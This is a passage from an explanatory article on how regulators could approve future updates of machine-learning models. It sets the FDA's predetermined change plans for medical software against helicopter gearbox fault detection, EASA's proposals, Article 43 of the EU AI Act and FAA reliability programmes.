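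The device must stay within its intended use, and a change that the plan does not describe must go through the normal procedure. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, which preceded the current rules, illustrates where the limit might be with hypothetical software that detects when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. Under its proposal, the manufacturer could retrain the software to reduce false alarms if it had specified this change beforehand. But if the new version could also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer would have to return to the FDA before making that claim. Similarly, a gearbox plan for reducing false alarms would not allow a supplier to start predicting remaining useful life.

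The main advantage of such a plan is that the manufacturer and the regulator agree on the tests before anyone knows the results. It also removes the delay of a new application as a reason to leave a flawed model in service. But the regulator has to judge a model that does not exist yet, and a badly chosen criterion could let through a series of poor updates.

Changes to gearbox models are also harder to test than changes to many medical imaging models, because confirmed faults are rare. A hospital can often collect hundreds of new scans with a confirmed diagnosis, while a helicopter operator may see one spalled bearing every two years. Repeated testing on the same few faults would make the protected test set less reliable. A plan therefore seems more suitable for changes that operators can verify with plentiful healthy data, such as updating a baseline or reducing false alarms. It should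 still require the new version to find every known fault, which would guard against missing those faults but would not prove that detection has improved.

### Is there an equivalent in aviation?

In describing its proposal to Halldale, EASA mentioned nothing that amounts to advance approval of future model versions. Article 43 of the EU's AI Act does allow something similar. Under it, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the initial conformity assessment. But Article 43 is in Section 5 of the Act's third chapter, and EASA describes its proposal as a response to Section 2. Aviation rules can therefore meet the requirements of Section 2 without adopting the provision on planned changes.

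EASA could still reach a similar result through its existing system. Approved design organisations can already hold the privilege of approving minor changes themselves. EASA's 2024 guidance says that AI may require new criteria for classifying design changes, and that the scope of an organisation's approval would have to reflect its privileges. If EASA classified a narrow retraining as minor, a manufacturer with that privilege could release it without separate EASA approval. EASA would then rely on the organisation's competence, whereas the FDA examines the plan for a particular product. EASA's planned second proposal would be an obvious place to settle whether such retraining counts as minor.

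American operators can already make some changes by methods the FAA has approved in advance, an approach similar to the FDA's. An airline can change inspection intervals through an approved reliability programme, and the FAA accepts data from a system certified for credit as an input to that programme. The airline can also change alert levels by the procedure described earlier. The circular applies this approach to maintenance tasks and alert levels, but does not mention models that the supplier retrains.

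Operators that use a system only as extra advice can write a change plan into the supplier's contract without waiting for regulators. The plan would set out the permitted changes, the tests and the right to keep the old version. If it works for a few years, a regulator could also use its records to see how often updates failed the tests and whether any update that passed later missed a fault.
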